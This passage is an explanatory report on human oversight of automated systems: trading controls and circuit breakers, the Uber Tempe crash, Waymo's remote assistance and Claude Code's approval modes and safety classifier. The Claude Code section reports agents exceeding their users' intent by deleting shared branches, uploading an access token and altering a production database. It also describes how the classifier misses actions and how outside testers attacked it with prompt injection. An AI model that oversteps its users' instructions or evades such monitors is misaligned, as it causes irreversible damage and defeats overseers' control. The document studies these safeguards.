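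But the check has to be in the right place. Knight checked orders before they reached SMARS, but the fault was inside SMARS. The SEC suggested a control that compares the orders leaving the router with those entering it, which could have exposed the mismatch almost at once. Knight also limited how far an order's price could be from the best market quote, but that control did not cover the 212 orders, which had arrived before the opening.

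Firms can also choose what happens when an order reaches a limit. FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, guidance from the U.S. brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, describes "hard" blocks, which stop an order, and "soft" blocks, which let a person decide whether to release it. Soft blocks are a form of escalation, and their value depends on how carefully people review the orders. FINRA recommends that staff record their reasons for releasing an order and that a supervisor review those reasons separately.

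A *kill switch* cuts a whole trading system off from the market. A person can operate it, or it can work automatically when the system crosses a limit. The Market Access Rule doesn't mention kill switches by name, but the SEC criticized Knight for having no procedure to halt SMARS when it behaved abnormally. One of Knight's trading groups already used strategies that shut down automatically at a set loss. A manual switch also needs a rule for when to use it, such as "disconnect if an account is ten times over its limit and nobody can explain why within a minute". Otherwise staff may spend the time debating whether the problem is serious enough, which can also happen when people must decide whether to stop an AI evaluation.

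### Pausing the market

Exchanges have *circuit breakers*, which automatically pause trading when prices move too far and don't depend on any one broker's controls. The market-wide thresholds below come from NYSE's *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers FAQ* (2024), and the single-stock thresholds come from the LULD ("limit up, limit down") Plan Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026).

| What the halt covers | Threshold | Length of pause |
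|---|---|---|
| Whole market, level 1 | S&P 500 share index down 7% from the previous close | At least 15 minutes |
| Whole market, level 2 | Index down 13% | At least 15 minutes |
| Whole market, level 3 | Index down 20% | Rest of the day |
| Large companies and some funds, above $3 | 5% above or below the recent average price | 5 minutes |
| Most other shares and funds, above $3 | 10% above or below | 5 minutes |
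| Shares from $0.75 to $3 | 20% above or below | 5 minutes |
| Shares under $0.75 | 15 cents or 75%, whichever is less | 5 minutes |

The first two market-wide levels apply only between 9:30 a.m. and 3:25 p.m., and each can halt trading only once a day. The single-stock bands follow the average price over the previous five minutes, and some of them double in width for the last 25 minutes of trading. If a large company's shares have averaged $25, for example, nobody can trade them below $23.75 or above $26.25. Trading pauses only if the best offer to sell stays at the lower edge, or the best bid at the upper edge, for 15 seconds. In 2025 quotes reached the edge of a band this way 97,195 times, but only 10,763 pauses followed, so most cases resolved within 15 seconds.

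Overnight trading will have different rules. The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026) approved 20 percent price bands, which the exchanges expected to introduce on 6 December 2026. Trading systems will have to block trades outside those bands, but trading will not pause automatically. The exchange that lists the stock will decide whether to halt it.

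A pause gives people time to review what is happening. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) describes four market-wide halts in March 2020, at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. Each time, the New York Stock Exchange opened a conference call with other exchanges and regulators before the index reached the threshold for a halt, and kept it open until all shares could trade again. Share trading halted automatically, but the futures exchange CME halted its trading by hand after hearing the announcement on the call, about a minute late each time. Traders exchanged about 4,400 contracts during those delays.

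### What the limits miss

A limit does not prevent harm below its threshold. In the "Flash Crash" of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones share index fell about nine percent and rebounded within minutes. The market-wide threshold was then ten percent, so trading continued, although some shares sold for a penny. Regulators later lowered the threshold and introduced the single-stock bands. But a band that follows the price can still allow a steady decline. A share that fell four percent every five minutes would stay within a five percent band around its recent average, yet lose about 31 percent of its value in 45 minutes.

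The measurements used for limits and halts miss some harm. Market-wide halts respond to a falling index, but Knight was buying some stocks and selling others, so its effects on an index would have partly cancelled out. Knight's internal position limits did not count outstanding orders. FINRA still finds firms that exclude some types of order from their checks, or that run several separate controls without considering the total.

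Stopping one market can also disrupt another. *Market impacts of circuit breakers* (Guillaumie, Loiacono and colleagues, 2020) examined halts in a sample of 10,000 financial instruments on EU trading venues in 2016. When a share's main venue paused, other venues could continue trading it, but activity there dropped drastically because investors waited for the main venue to set a new price. The paper calls this a "hidden" circuit breaker. An investor who needed to sell could not count on finding a buyer elsewhere.

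### Whether halts calm or hasten selling

A trading halt gives investors time to reconsider, but those who expect one may sell sooner for fear of being unable to sell later. Economists call this the *magnet effect*. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) modelled a market with and without a market-wide halt. With the halt, prices became much more volatile near the threshold, which made a halt more likely. The paper's analysis of market data supported this prediction.

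China's experience fits this account. In January 2016 it introduced a rule that halted trading for 15 minutes after a five percent fall and, after a seven percent fall, closed the market for the rest of the day. The first halt came on the first trading day. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* found that the halts on 4 and 7 January failed to stabilize the market and contributed to volatility.

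The MWCB Working Group, however, found that volatility subsided when trading resumed after the March 2020 halts, and saw no sign of a magnet effect at the 7 or 13 percent thresholds. The World Federation of Exchanges, an industry group, found that traders tended to hold back from aggressive trading just before the halts. Exchanges run these halts and have an interest in defending them. Three of the four halts came within six minutes of the opening, one of them after a single second, which left little time for a rush to sell during regular trading. Volatility might also have fallen without a pause, since extreme volatility rarely lasts.

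The spacing of the thresholds may explain part of the disagreement. China's were two percentage points apart, and the second closed the market for the day. The United States had a similar arrangement in October 1997, when prices fell to the second threshold 24 minutes after trading resumed from the first halt. The Working Group reports that having the thresholds so close together may have added to the selling. In 2020 the next threshold was six points away and would have brought only another short pause, so investors had less reason to rush to sell.

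Guillaumie and colleagues found that prices were significantly less volatile after the European halts, but that the gap between buying and selling prices widened, which makes trading more expensive. They also explain that halts work better against price swings without new information behind them than against swings caused by real news. Knight's orders caused an extreme case of the first kind. A pause would have given people time to find the fault, and there was no bad news to push prices down once trading resumed. In March 2020, the pandemic continued after every pause, and the index fell further each time.

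## Driverless cars: watching the road, and answering when the car asks for help

People supervise driverless cars in two main ways. An operator can sit behind the wheel, watch the road constantly and take over if the car makes a mistake. Or the driver's seat can be empty, with the car contacting a remote worker when it needs help deciding how to proceed. Continuous watching failed in a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. Remote help ran short in San Francisco in December 2025, when a power cut caused too many cars to request it at once.

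### The crash in Tempe

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental self-driving software hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road, away from any crosswalk. The operator's job was to watch the road with her hands hovering above the wheel and a foot above the brake. In *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates U.S. transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data and from a camera facing the operator.

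| Seconds before impact | Software | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Has not detected the pedestrian | Looks down |
| 5.6 | Detects her and classes her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "other" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classes her as a bicycle, not in the car's path | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Classes her as "other", partly in the car's lane, and plans to steer around her | Looking down |
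| 1.2 | Classes her as a bicycle in the car's path, recognizes an emergency and holds back from braking | Looks up about 0.2 seconds later |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and begins to slow gently | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages | Turns the wheel |

Uber had not designed the software to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Each time the software reclassified the woman, it discarded its record of where she had been, so it could not detect that she was walking into the car's lane.

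Uber deliberately built in the one-second pause before braking because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake hard for no reason. Meanwhile, the software checked the hazard and the operator had a chance to take over, but no sound alerted her when the pause began. After the pause, the software would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision completely. Otherwise, it would by default sound an alert and slow down gently, and the car was still doing 39 mph when it hit the woman.

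The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and start reacting. The car came out of a curve 3.9 seconds before impact and needed about 2.1 seconds to stop. But the operator was streaming a television show on her phone. Nineteen minutes earlier, she had taken control three seconds after an alert sounded because the software was disengaging. The alert before the crash sounded only about 0.2 seconds before impact.

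The Volvo also had its own emergency braking, which Uber had disabled while Uber's software was driving because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize between competing commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's path, assuming that the sensors worked perfectly. Its system would have started braking 1.4 seconds before impact, too late to stop the car but usually early enough to let her walk clear. The car missed her in 17 variations and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

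The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety practices as contributing factors. About five months before the crash, Uber had gone from two operators per car to one. Supervisors rarely reviewed recordings from the cameras facing operators. On this trip the operator looked down for 34 percent of the time the car was moving, so even a few randomly chosen minutes of video would probably have revealed the problem. After the crash, Uber put a second operator back in each car, monitored operators' attention in real time and kept Volvo's emergency braking switched on.

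### Why attention fades

Even people who are trying to pay attention get worse at spotting rare events over time. Psychologists call this the *vigilance decrement*. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) traces the research to 1943, when Norman Mackworth studied why British airmen missed German submarines on their radar screens. He had people watch a clock hand for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. Their detection rate fell sharply over the first half hour and more gradually after that.

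People who monitor automated cars also miss more hazards as time passes. Mishler and Chen, in *Boring but Demanding*, showed 117 licensed drivers a 45-minute video of a simulated drive in a car that steered itself. An oncoming car passed about every two seconds, and 68 of the 1,350 cars crossed the centre line. Participants had five seconds to press a key each time this happened. They missed 1.3 percent of these cars in the first quarter of the test and 6.2 percent in the last. Their average response time also rose, from 1.03 to 1.11 seconds.

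Those losses may understate the problem, because the task was fairly easy and a hazard appeared about every 40 seconds. An operator in a real test car might wait hours for one. Rice University's *Warning automated cars and their operators fail to detect dangers* (2019) describes a harder simulation, in which 60 drivers had to tell dangerously stopped cars from safely stopped ones. Even in the first ten minutes they got at best about 88 percent right, and their accuracy fell by 7 to 21 percent over 40 minutes. The NTSB adds that people are worse at detecting failures in systems that seldom fail. Someone who does notice a failure may still take over slowly because of the out-of-the-loop performance problem that also affected Patriot crews.

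Psychologists disagree about what causes the decline. Watchers may become less able to tell a hazard from an ordinary event, or more reluctant to report one. They may also stop looking for a while. Klein and Feltmate (2025) point out in *The vigilance decrement* that such lapses are hard to distinguish from a mixture of the other two causes. The cause matters because a clearer display won't help someone who is looking elsewhere.

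Telling people to concentrate doesn't seem to help. Klein and Feltmate report that Mackworth's participants did no better when he urged them to be more attentive, but that a phone call, a half-hour break or feedback could reduce or remove the decline. Mishler and Chen tried something similar, asking one group eight easy questions during the drive, such as whether January is the first month of the year. That group caught 98.0 percent of the hazards, compared with 94.5 percent for a group asked no questions. Questions about the road made no difference, probably because participants had to look around for the answers. So a short spoken interruption may refresh a watcher without taking their eyes off the road, unlike a television show.

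### Answering the car's questions

Remote workers at Waymo, the leading U.S. robotaxi company, don't continuously monitor any car, according to the company's *Advice, not control* (2026). The car's software sends a request for specific information, a worker replies with advice, and the software can use or reject it. This is escalation at the machine's request. The worker is in the loop for a manoeuvre while the car waits for an answer it needs, but out of the loop for the rest of the drive, including emergency braking.

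Waymo told Senator Ed Markey in February 2026 that its remote assistance workers do not steer or drive the cars. According to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026), only a U.S.-based team that handles crashes and safety incidents could move a stopped car.

The connection delay is one reason to leave the driving to the car. Waymo reports a median one-way delay of 150 milliseconds for its U.S. centres and 250 for those abroad. A remote driver would have to wait for the picture to arrive and the command to travel back, which takes 0.3 seconds from a U.S. centre. A car at 45 mph covers about six metres in that time, not counting the driver's reaction time. The delay hardly matters to someone answering a question for a car that has stopped. Sheridan's supervisory control dealt with the delay in operating remote arms in a similar way.

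Koopman (2026), in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, rejects the distinction between remote assistance and remote driving, and insists that all robotaxis have remote drivers. He cares whether the car and the remote assistant are acceptably safe together. This test is more useful for passengers, because wrong or late advice can cause trouble even if the worker never touches a steering control.

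### The San Francisco power cut

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but they sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that choice. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. It also says that these requests spiked, a backlog built up, and slow answers added to congestion in some cases. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) describes videos of cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

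Cars waiting for help stayed where they were by default. That is reasonable for one car on a quiet street, but many stopped cars can block a city's junctions when emergency services need to get through. Waymo eventually paused its service, directed the cars to pull over and brought them back to their depots in waves.

### How many cars one person can help

Waymo had about 70 remote workers on duty at any time for 3,000 cars in February 2026, or one for every 43 cars. Whether that is enough depends on how often the cars ask. Markey put that question to seven companies and none of them disclosed the answer, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). The numbers of requests below are therefore invented, but the arithmetic is general:

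people kept busy = requests per hour × hours needed to handle each request.

If each of 3,000 cars requests help once an hour and each answer takes 30 seconds, the requests keep 25 people busy (3,000 × 30/3,600).

| Requests per car per hour | People kept busy | With 70 people on duty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 45 free on average |
| 2.8 | 70 | Nobody free, and waits grow |
| 5 | 125 | Backlog grows by 110 requests a minute |

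In the last case, 1,100 requests would be waiting after ten minutes, and a request sent then would wait almost eight minutes. A real backlog would grow more slowly once many cars were stuck, because a car that is already waiting might not send another request.

On an ordinary day, cars get into difficulty for unrelated reasons, such as a badly parked van in one street and roadworks in another, so their requests are spread out and a shared team can keep up with them. Suppose 40 people serve the 3,000 cars, each car asks for help once an hour at random, and answers take 30 seconds on average. By a standard queueing formula, only about 0.4 percent of requests would have to wait. If each person instead answered only their own 75 cars, 62.5 percent would have to wait, because requests would often queue for a busy person while colleagues sat idle.

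Sharing stops working when many cars need help at the same moment, as in a citywide power cut, because no colleague is free to take the extra requests. Waymo could hire enough people for the worst hour, but in this example 100 of the 125 would have nothing to do on a normal day.

Engineers use similar estimates for other machines. *FleetScape* (2026), a paper on controlling groups of drones, describes *fan-out*, which uses the time a drone is active and the time each interaction takes to estimate how many drones one person can control. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) calculates that ten laboratory robots would take up 8.5 to 30.8 percent of a shared operator's time, depending on the task, but warns that such averages don't show the maximum number of simultaneous alerts or the longest waiting time. Field studies of much larger groups support the warning. *GURU* (2026) cites research in which one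 person supervised 100 robots, but with a workload that repeatedly crossed the overload threshold.

When many requests for help share a cause, a single decision can answer them. After the power cut, Waymo began giving its whole fleet information about regional outages so that cars could cross dark junctions more decisively. This anticipatory oversight takes far less work than confirming each crossing. But if the new rule is wrong for some type of junction, every car may repeat the mistake there, and fewer of them will stop to request help.

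### Trouble the car does not recognize

A car can ask for help only if its software detects that something is wrong. In Tempe, the software tracked the woman for more than four seconds without recognizing an emergency. If that car had relied on a remote worker, nothing would have triggered a request for help until 1.2 seconds before impact. Sending a picture and receiving an answer would have taken a quarter of that time, even if the worker had replied instantly.

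A more recent crash may be another case of a car failing to recognize a danger, but the NTSB had not determined the cause when it described the crash. A driverless Waymo hit a student pedestrian in Santa Monica, California. The student reported minor injuries, and federal regulators opened an evaluation on 28 January 2026. Waymo's remote workers don't watch the cars continuously, so they can't be expected to notice a danger that the software has missed.

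Making cars request help more often would catch some of these cases, but only where the software registers some uncertainty. It would also lengthen the queue, and workers who approve hundreds of harmless requests may start to approve them without looking closely.

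## Claude Code: approving commands, approving plans and handing approval to a classifier

Claude Code is a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic. The user describes a task, such as fixing a bug, and a language model proposes an action, which might be reading a file, changing code or running a command. A program on the user's computer carries it out and returns the result, and the model proposes the next action. Unlike a Patriot battery, the agent can pause before any action for as long as a person needs to answer. But in Anthropic's test, people approved most of the dangerous commands they encountered. Since August 2026, a second model has made most approval decisions by default.

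Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives examples of harmful agent behavior from the company's internal log. One agent misread an instruction and deleted branches, which are separate lines of work, from a shared code repository. A second uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster. A third tried to alter a production database, which a live service depends on. Anthropic attributes all three incidents to "overeager" agents, which pursued the user's task but went further than the user intended.

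### Four ways to supervise the same agent

Anthropic's *Permission modes*, part of the product's documentation, describes several settings. These four differ most in what they ask of the user:

| Mode | What runs without asking the user | If the user does nothing | The user's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | Reading project files and some harmless commands | The agent waits at the next prompt | In the loop for each action that needs a prompt |
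| Plan | Research, but no changes to the code | The agent waits with its plan | In the loop for the plan |
| Auto | Whatever fixed rules or the second model allow | The agent carries on | On the loop, if the user can interrupt in time |
| Bypass | Almost everything | The agent carries on | On the loop, if the user can interrupt in time |

In auto mode, a second model, called the *classifier*, allows or blocks each action that the fixed rules don't settle, instead of a person doing so. Manual mode was the default until 14 August 2026, when Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans. Later versions extended that default to every plan.

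### Approval fatigue

Users approved 97 percent of permission prompts in Claude Code in August 2026, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The company takes this as a sign of *approval fatigue*, the decline in attention as a person answers many requests.

A high approval rate alone is weak evidence of reviewer fatigue. If nearly every request is harmless, a careful reviewer will also approve nearly every one. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, describe an automatic reviewer at OpenAI that approved about 99 percent of requests, a rate that can't be due to fatigue because the reviewer is software.

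Many users avoid the prompts. Anthropic found that 62 percent had used bypass mode or told Claude Code not to ask again about a shell command (a text instruction to the computer's operating system). A quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. Nearly half of active command-line users had written standing rules allowing some shell commands, and many of those rules covered any program in Python or another common language. Such a rule permits almost anything, because a Python program can delete files or send them elsewhere. Trębacz and colleagues found the same kind of rule among a sizeable minority of users in OpenAI's internal traffic.

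Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that the approver's job is badly designed. The person who judges whether each step is safe also wants the work finished, and so has a reason to approve it. To judge well, approvers also have to keep track of the agent's goal, its earlier actions and the state of the project, and a prompt showing one command gives them little help. Mitchell and colleagues extend Bainbridge's irony of automation to these agents, arguing that "oversight degrades the overseer" because prolonged use wears down the skills and attention that supervision requires.

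### The test with planted commands

Anthropic tested approvers directly by hiring 1,053 professional testers, through a research vendor, for what the testers understood to be a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving it did no harm.

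The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6 percent. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent. Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers blocked six that the classifier allowed. The remaining figures follow by subtraction:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
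| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both the testers and the classifier would have stopped 943 commands instead of the classifier's 937, raising the share stopped from 89.0 to 89.6 percent. A second check is most useful when it catches what the first one misses, but the testers did worse on the commands the classifier allowed, blocking only 5.2 percent of them, compared with 14.6 percent of those it blocked. If their mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have caught about 16 of its 116 misses. Some commands probably looked more innocent than others to both the testers and the classifier.

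The testers blocked about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. This fits the vigilance decrement seen in people who monitor automated cars, although some of the drop may be because testers who click quickly see more prompts and so make up more of the later results. Fatigue can't be the main reason testers approved dangerous commands, because they approved roughly five out of six even early in a session. A rest break would at best have returned them to that rate.

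Anthropic sells the product it was testing. The study also used commands whose danger was visible in the text, which suits a classifier that reads text. The testers had no files of their own to lose and may have assumed that nothing in a test environment mattered. A developer may also recognize the name of a database that customers depend on, which no tester could do. But people who know they are being evaluated usually take more care. The gap is wide enough that the classifier very likely beats quick approval of plainly dangerous commands. This doesn't establish how it compares with an attentive developer working on a familiar system. Anthropic was more cautious on that point in its earlier article, where it described switching to auto mode as "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action.

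### How auto mode decides

Auto mode sorts actions into three tiers, so that the classifier reviews only those that could do real damage:

1. Tools that can't change anything, such as file reading and text search, run at once. So do actions that the user's own rules allow, except that auto mode suspends very broad rules such as "any Python program".
2. Edits to files inside the project also run at once, because the user can review and undo them through version control, the software that records each change to the code.
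3. Shell commands, web requests, changes to files elsewhere and most other actions go to the classifier.

The classifier works in two stages. It first gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to block if in doubt, and most actions pass. If it flags an action, it examines the same material again and reasons step by step before deciding.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the output of earlier commands. Anthropic removed the explanations so that the agent could not use them to get an action approved. Removing the output also keeps hostile text in a web page or file from reaching the classifier directly. As a result, the classifier sometimes lacks context. If the agent proposes to cancel "job abc123" and the user never named that job, nothing in the classifier's input shows whether the agent looked up the ID or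 made it up.

The classifier's instructions treat anything the user didn't ask for as unauthorized, so "Clean up my branches" doesn't permit deleting a whole batch of them. A user can also set limits in conversation, such as not deploying anything before a review. But the classifier rereads these limits from the transcript each time, and a limit can be lost in a long session because the software may shorten the transcript and drop the message that set it. Anthropic's documentation recommends a written "deny" rule for anything that must never happen.

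When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and usually looks for a safer way to continue. At Anthropic, auto mode stopped an agent that was about to kill processes across roughly two thousand units of a computing cluster and delete training jobs that used hundreds of processors. If the classifier gives no verdict, for example because a check times out, the action doesn't run.

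If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and the user gets prompts again. Approving the prompted action turns auto mode back on. This escalation directs the user's attention to sessions in which the agent keeps attempting blocked actions. It can't bring in the user when the classifier allows a single harmful action. It also doesn't help when the agent runs from a script with nobody to prompt. In that case, the blocked action doesn't run, but the agent keeps working.

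### What the classifier misses

Anthropic measured false alarms on 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents. The first stage alone would have blocked 8.5 percent of the harmless actions, and both stages together blocked 0.4 percent.

With this improvement, the classifier also missed more of the actions it should have blocked. Anthropic collected 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped. The first stage missed 6.6 percent of them and the full system missed 17 percent, or about nine. With so few cases, the full system's true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 percent. The cases came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it afterwards, so they don't include harmful actions that nobody noticed. These figures are for an earlier version of the classifier, which ran on an older model than the current default.

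Some of those 52 actions are in the collection because a person refused them. This shows that people working on their own systems do stop some overreaching actions, which is useful to weigh against the test with hired testers. Anthropic doesn't report how many of the classifier's nine or so misses were actions that a person had refused.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as authorized by the user. For example, a user might have said "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) without mentioning overwriting the project's history. People make the same mistake when they read too much into a colleague's vague instruction. Anthropic says it has not found a fix worth its side effects.

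Outside testers have tried to defeat the system. After the firm Apollo Research shared successful attacks, Anthropic strengthened the classifier, and its miss rate on such attacks fell from 12 to 7 percent. In another evaluation that Anthropic commissioned, testers tried *prompt injection*, hiding instructions in material the agent reads. None of 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. That result is weak evidence that the classifier works, because Anthropic's latest models themselves resisted nearly all of the attacks in bypass mode, where only 0.09 percent succeeded on average.

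Anyone who judges a command by its text can also miss what it will do. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "make clean", a common command for removing temporary files before rebuilding a program. A file in the project defines what the command does, so it can delete temporary files in one project and the source code and its history in another. An approver who sees only the command can't tell these cases apart, however closely they read it.

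Wu and colleagues built 102 tasks with hidden dangers of this kind and gave each a harmless twin with the same request and the same command. They ran auto mode with other companies' models as both agent and classifier, so the results don't measure Anthropic's standard product. Harm occurred in 62.7 percent of the dangerous tasks. They replaced the classifier with their own system, Caper, which first runs the command in an isolated copy of the project. A reviewing model receives a short report of what changed, and Caper keeps or discards the result. Harm fell to 6.9 percent, and Caper blocked only 2 percent of the harmless twins.

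Showing the reviewer more of the conversation worked less well. In a version of Caper without the report of effects, a reviewer that saw the whole dialogue allowed less harm than one that saw only the command (17.6 percent against 44.1). But it also blocked 61.8 percent of the harmless twins, so it was stricter but not much better at telling harmful commands from harmless ones.

The tasks deliberately concealed the danger, so they don't show how often this happens in ordinary work. On a broader set of 682 tasks, replacing the classifier with Caper reduced harm from 14.8 to 10.0 percent, a much smaller gain. Caper also can't take back anything that has left the isolated copy, such as a message or a password, so Wu and colleagues cut off the copy's network access. Showing a command's effects would help human approvers too, because "This command will delete 340 source files" is far easier to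 judge than "make clean".

### Automatic review at OpenAI and Cursor

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, relies more on confinement. It runs commands in a *sandbox*, a restricted environment where they can change only certain files and normally can't reach the network. A separate agent automatically reviews requests to act outside the sandbox. According to OpenAI's documentation, routine actions inside it get no review.

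Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use:

- 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox.
- 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and refused seven.
- After four of the refusals the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user.

In manual mode, all 720 would have interrupted someone. The reviewer caught 90.3 percent of invented cases in which an agent overstepped, close to the classifier's 89 percent in Anthropic's tester study, though the two tests used different commands. Trębacz and colleagues warn that automatic review doesn't protect against a model that deliberately hides its intentions, because it could make its request sound innocent or do its damage inside the sandbox.

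Cursor, another maker of coding tools, lets its classifier open files before deciding. Gomes and McPeak, in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, explain that nobody can judge a command such as "python script.py" without knowing what is in the script. Reading the files addresses part of the "make clean" problem, but it exposes the classifier to text that Anthropic chose to keep from its own. When Wu and colleagues had their reviewer predict a command's effects from the files, it prevented about as much harm as it did with observed effects but still blocked 61.8 percent of the harmless twins.

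Cursor's classifier blocks about 4 percent of the actions it reviews, and users are interrupted at least once in about 7 percent of chats. Gomes and McPeak don't say how many dangerous actions it misses, but they checked its consistency by running the same cases repeatedly. If it allowed an action six times and blocked it four times, they usually concluded that its instructions were unclear and rewrote them. It would be worth checking human approvers the same way, but people remember their previous answers.

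### From approving to interrupting

Many users had moved away from approving each action before auto mode became the default. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20 percent of sessions, while people with around 750 sessions did so in over 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for newcomers. A turn is the agent's work from when it starts until it stops.

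Anthropic concludes that experienced users have changed how they supervise, from approving actions beforehand to stepping in when something goes wrong. It therefore argues that regulators should not require a person to approve every action. Anthropic sells autonomous agents, so this position also serves its commercial interests.

Other explanations are possible. Someone who approves each action can correct the agent by refusing, so they have less need to interrupt it. Interruptions would therefore rise somewhat just because users stopped approving each action. Anthropic adds that experienced users may take on harder tasks. The Decoder, a technology news site, read the same figures as showing that experienced users, who still left about 91 percent of turns alone, don't intervene much more often.

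The reasons for interrupting matter more than the rate. The two most common were that users wanted to supply missing information or a correction (32 percent) and that they found the agent slow, stuck or doing too much (17 percent). In another 7 percent of cases, users had received enough help to carry on by themselves. Anthropic used its own model to classify the interruptions. Most look like users steering the agent, and the figures don't show how often anyone stopped a dangerous command.

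A single command is hard to veto in time, because a shell command can delete a folder in a fraction of a second and may finish before the user has read it. Interrupting the agent can still prevent the next mistake, and the user can often undo the last one. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8 percent of the actions agents take through its API are irreversible, but at that rate a run of 1,000 actions would include about eight irreversible ones.

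It is also unclear how closely developers watch agents work. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 experienced developers in the summer of 2025, 12 of them at one large technology company. The developers rarely monitored an agent as it worked, and tended to notice trouble through indirect signs such as an unusually long run. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025), based on observations of 13 developers and a survey of 99, describes more active supervision. Its participants gave agents only a few tasks at a time and took care not to lose control. The two findings are compatible if developers keep control mainly through small tasks and careful planning, and watch little while the agent works.

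*Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an Anthropic article about satisfied customers, reports that Claude Code now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. An engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, runs three or four sessions at once and checks on them when needed. One of his agents worked from ten at night until five in the morning. If he was asleep for any of that time, he was out of the loop while he slept, even though the agent could still be interrupted.

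The same customers return to manual approval when a mistake would be hard to undo. The Nuro engineer checks each comment before his agent posts it on a colleague's code. An engineer at the software company Gusto checks each action when the agent works on production systems.

This sensible habit makes another of Anthropic's comparisons hard to interpret. The company had a model grade sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, judging how serious any harm was and whether the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3 percent of the flagged manual sessions and 2.4 percent of the flagged auto sessions. But if people choose manual mode for their riskiest work, manual sessions will contain more serious harm even when manual review works well.

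The percentages also cover only flagged sessions. Suppose, as an invented example, that the safety systems flagged 100 of every 100,000 manual sessions and 300 of every 100,000 auto sessions. Manual mode would then have about six seriously harmful sessions per 100,000 and auto mode about seven, so auto mode's apparent advantage would disappear. Without the flagging rates, this comparison adds little to the tester study.

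### Approving a plan

In plan mode, the agent reads the code, runs commands to explore it and writes a proposal. It normally can't edit the code until the user approves. Users rejected 39 percent of plans, compared with 3 percent of requests for single actions.

Anthropic presents this as a sign that people examine plans more closely. It is reasonable to expect this, because plans are rarer than command prompts and describe the work in terms of what the user wants. *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) found that developers put much of their supervisory effort into planning. Some had several agents criticize a plan and used the disagreements to find gaps.

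But a plan also offers far more to disagree with. A user may want a different design, a smaller change or a clearer description, for reasons unrelated to danger. The reject button is labelled "No, keep planning", so pressing it is an ordinary step in drafting. If users eventually approved every plan, a rejection rate of 39 percent would mean about 64 rejections for every 100 approvals (39/61), which is roughly what would happen if two in three developers asked for one revision.

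The 39 percent shows that people engage with plans instead of clicking through them, which the 97 percent can't show for commands. But the 39 percent doesn't show that people would notice a harmful step. Anthropic could test this by repeating its tester study with a dangerous step planted in a plan.

However carefully someone reviews a plan, they can judge only what is in it. Dhanorkar and colleagues found that developers treated the plan as a "faithful proxy" for what the agent did. One said he looked only at the plan and didn't care what happened in between. Another had learned that an agent could make an important technical decision, then forget it hours later and decide differently. For this reason, developers in *The Work Behind Delegation* kept the plan in view throughout the work instead of trusting the agent to remember it.

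An agent can also do harm while following the plan. A user might reasonably approve the step "Remove old build files and recompile" without learning that the agent would carry it out by running "make clean", which in that project deletes the source code.

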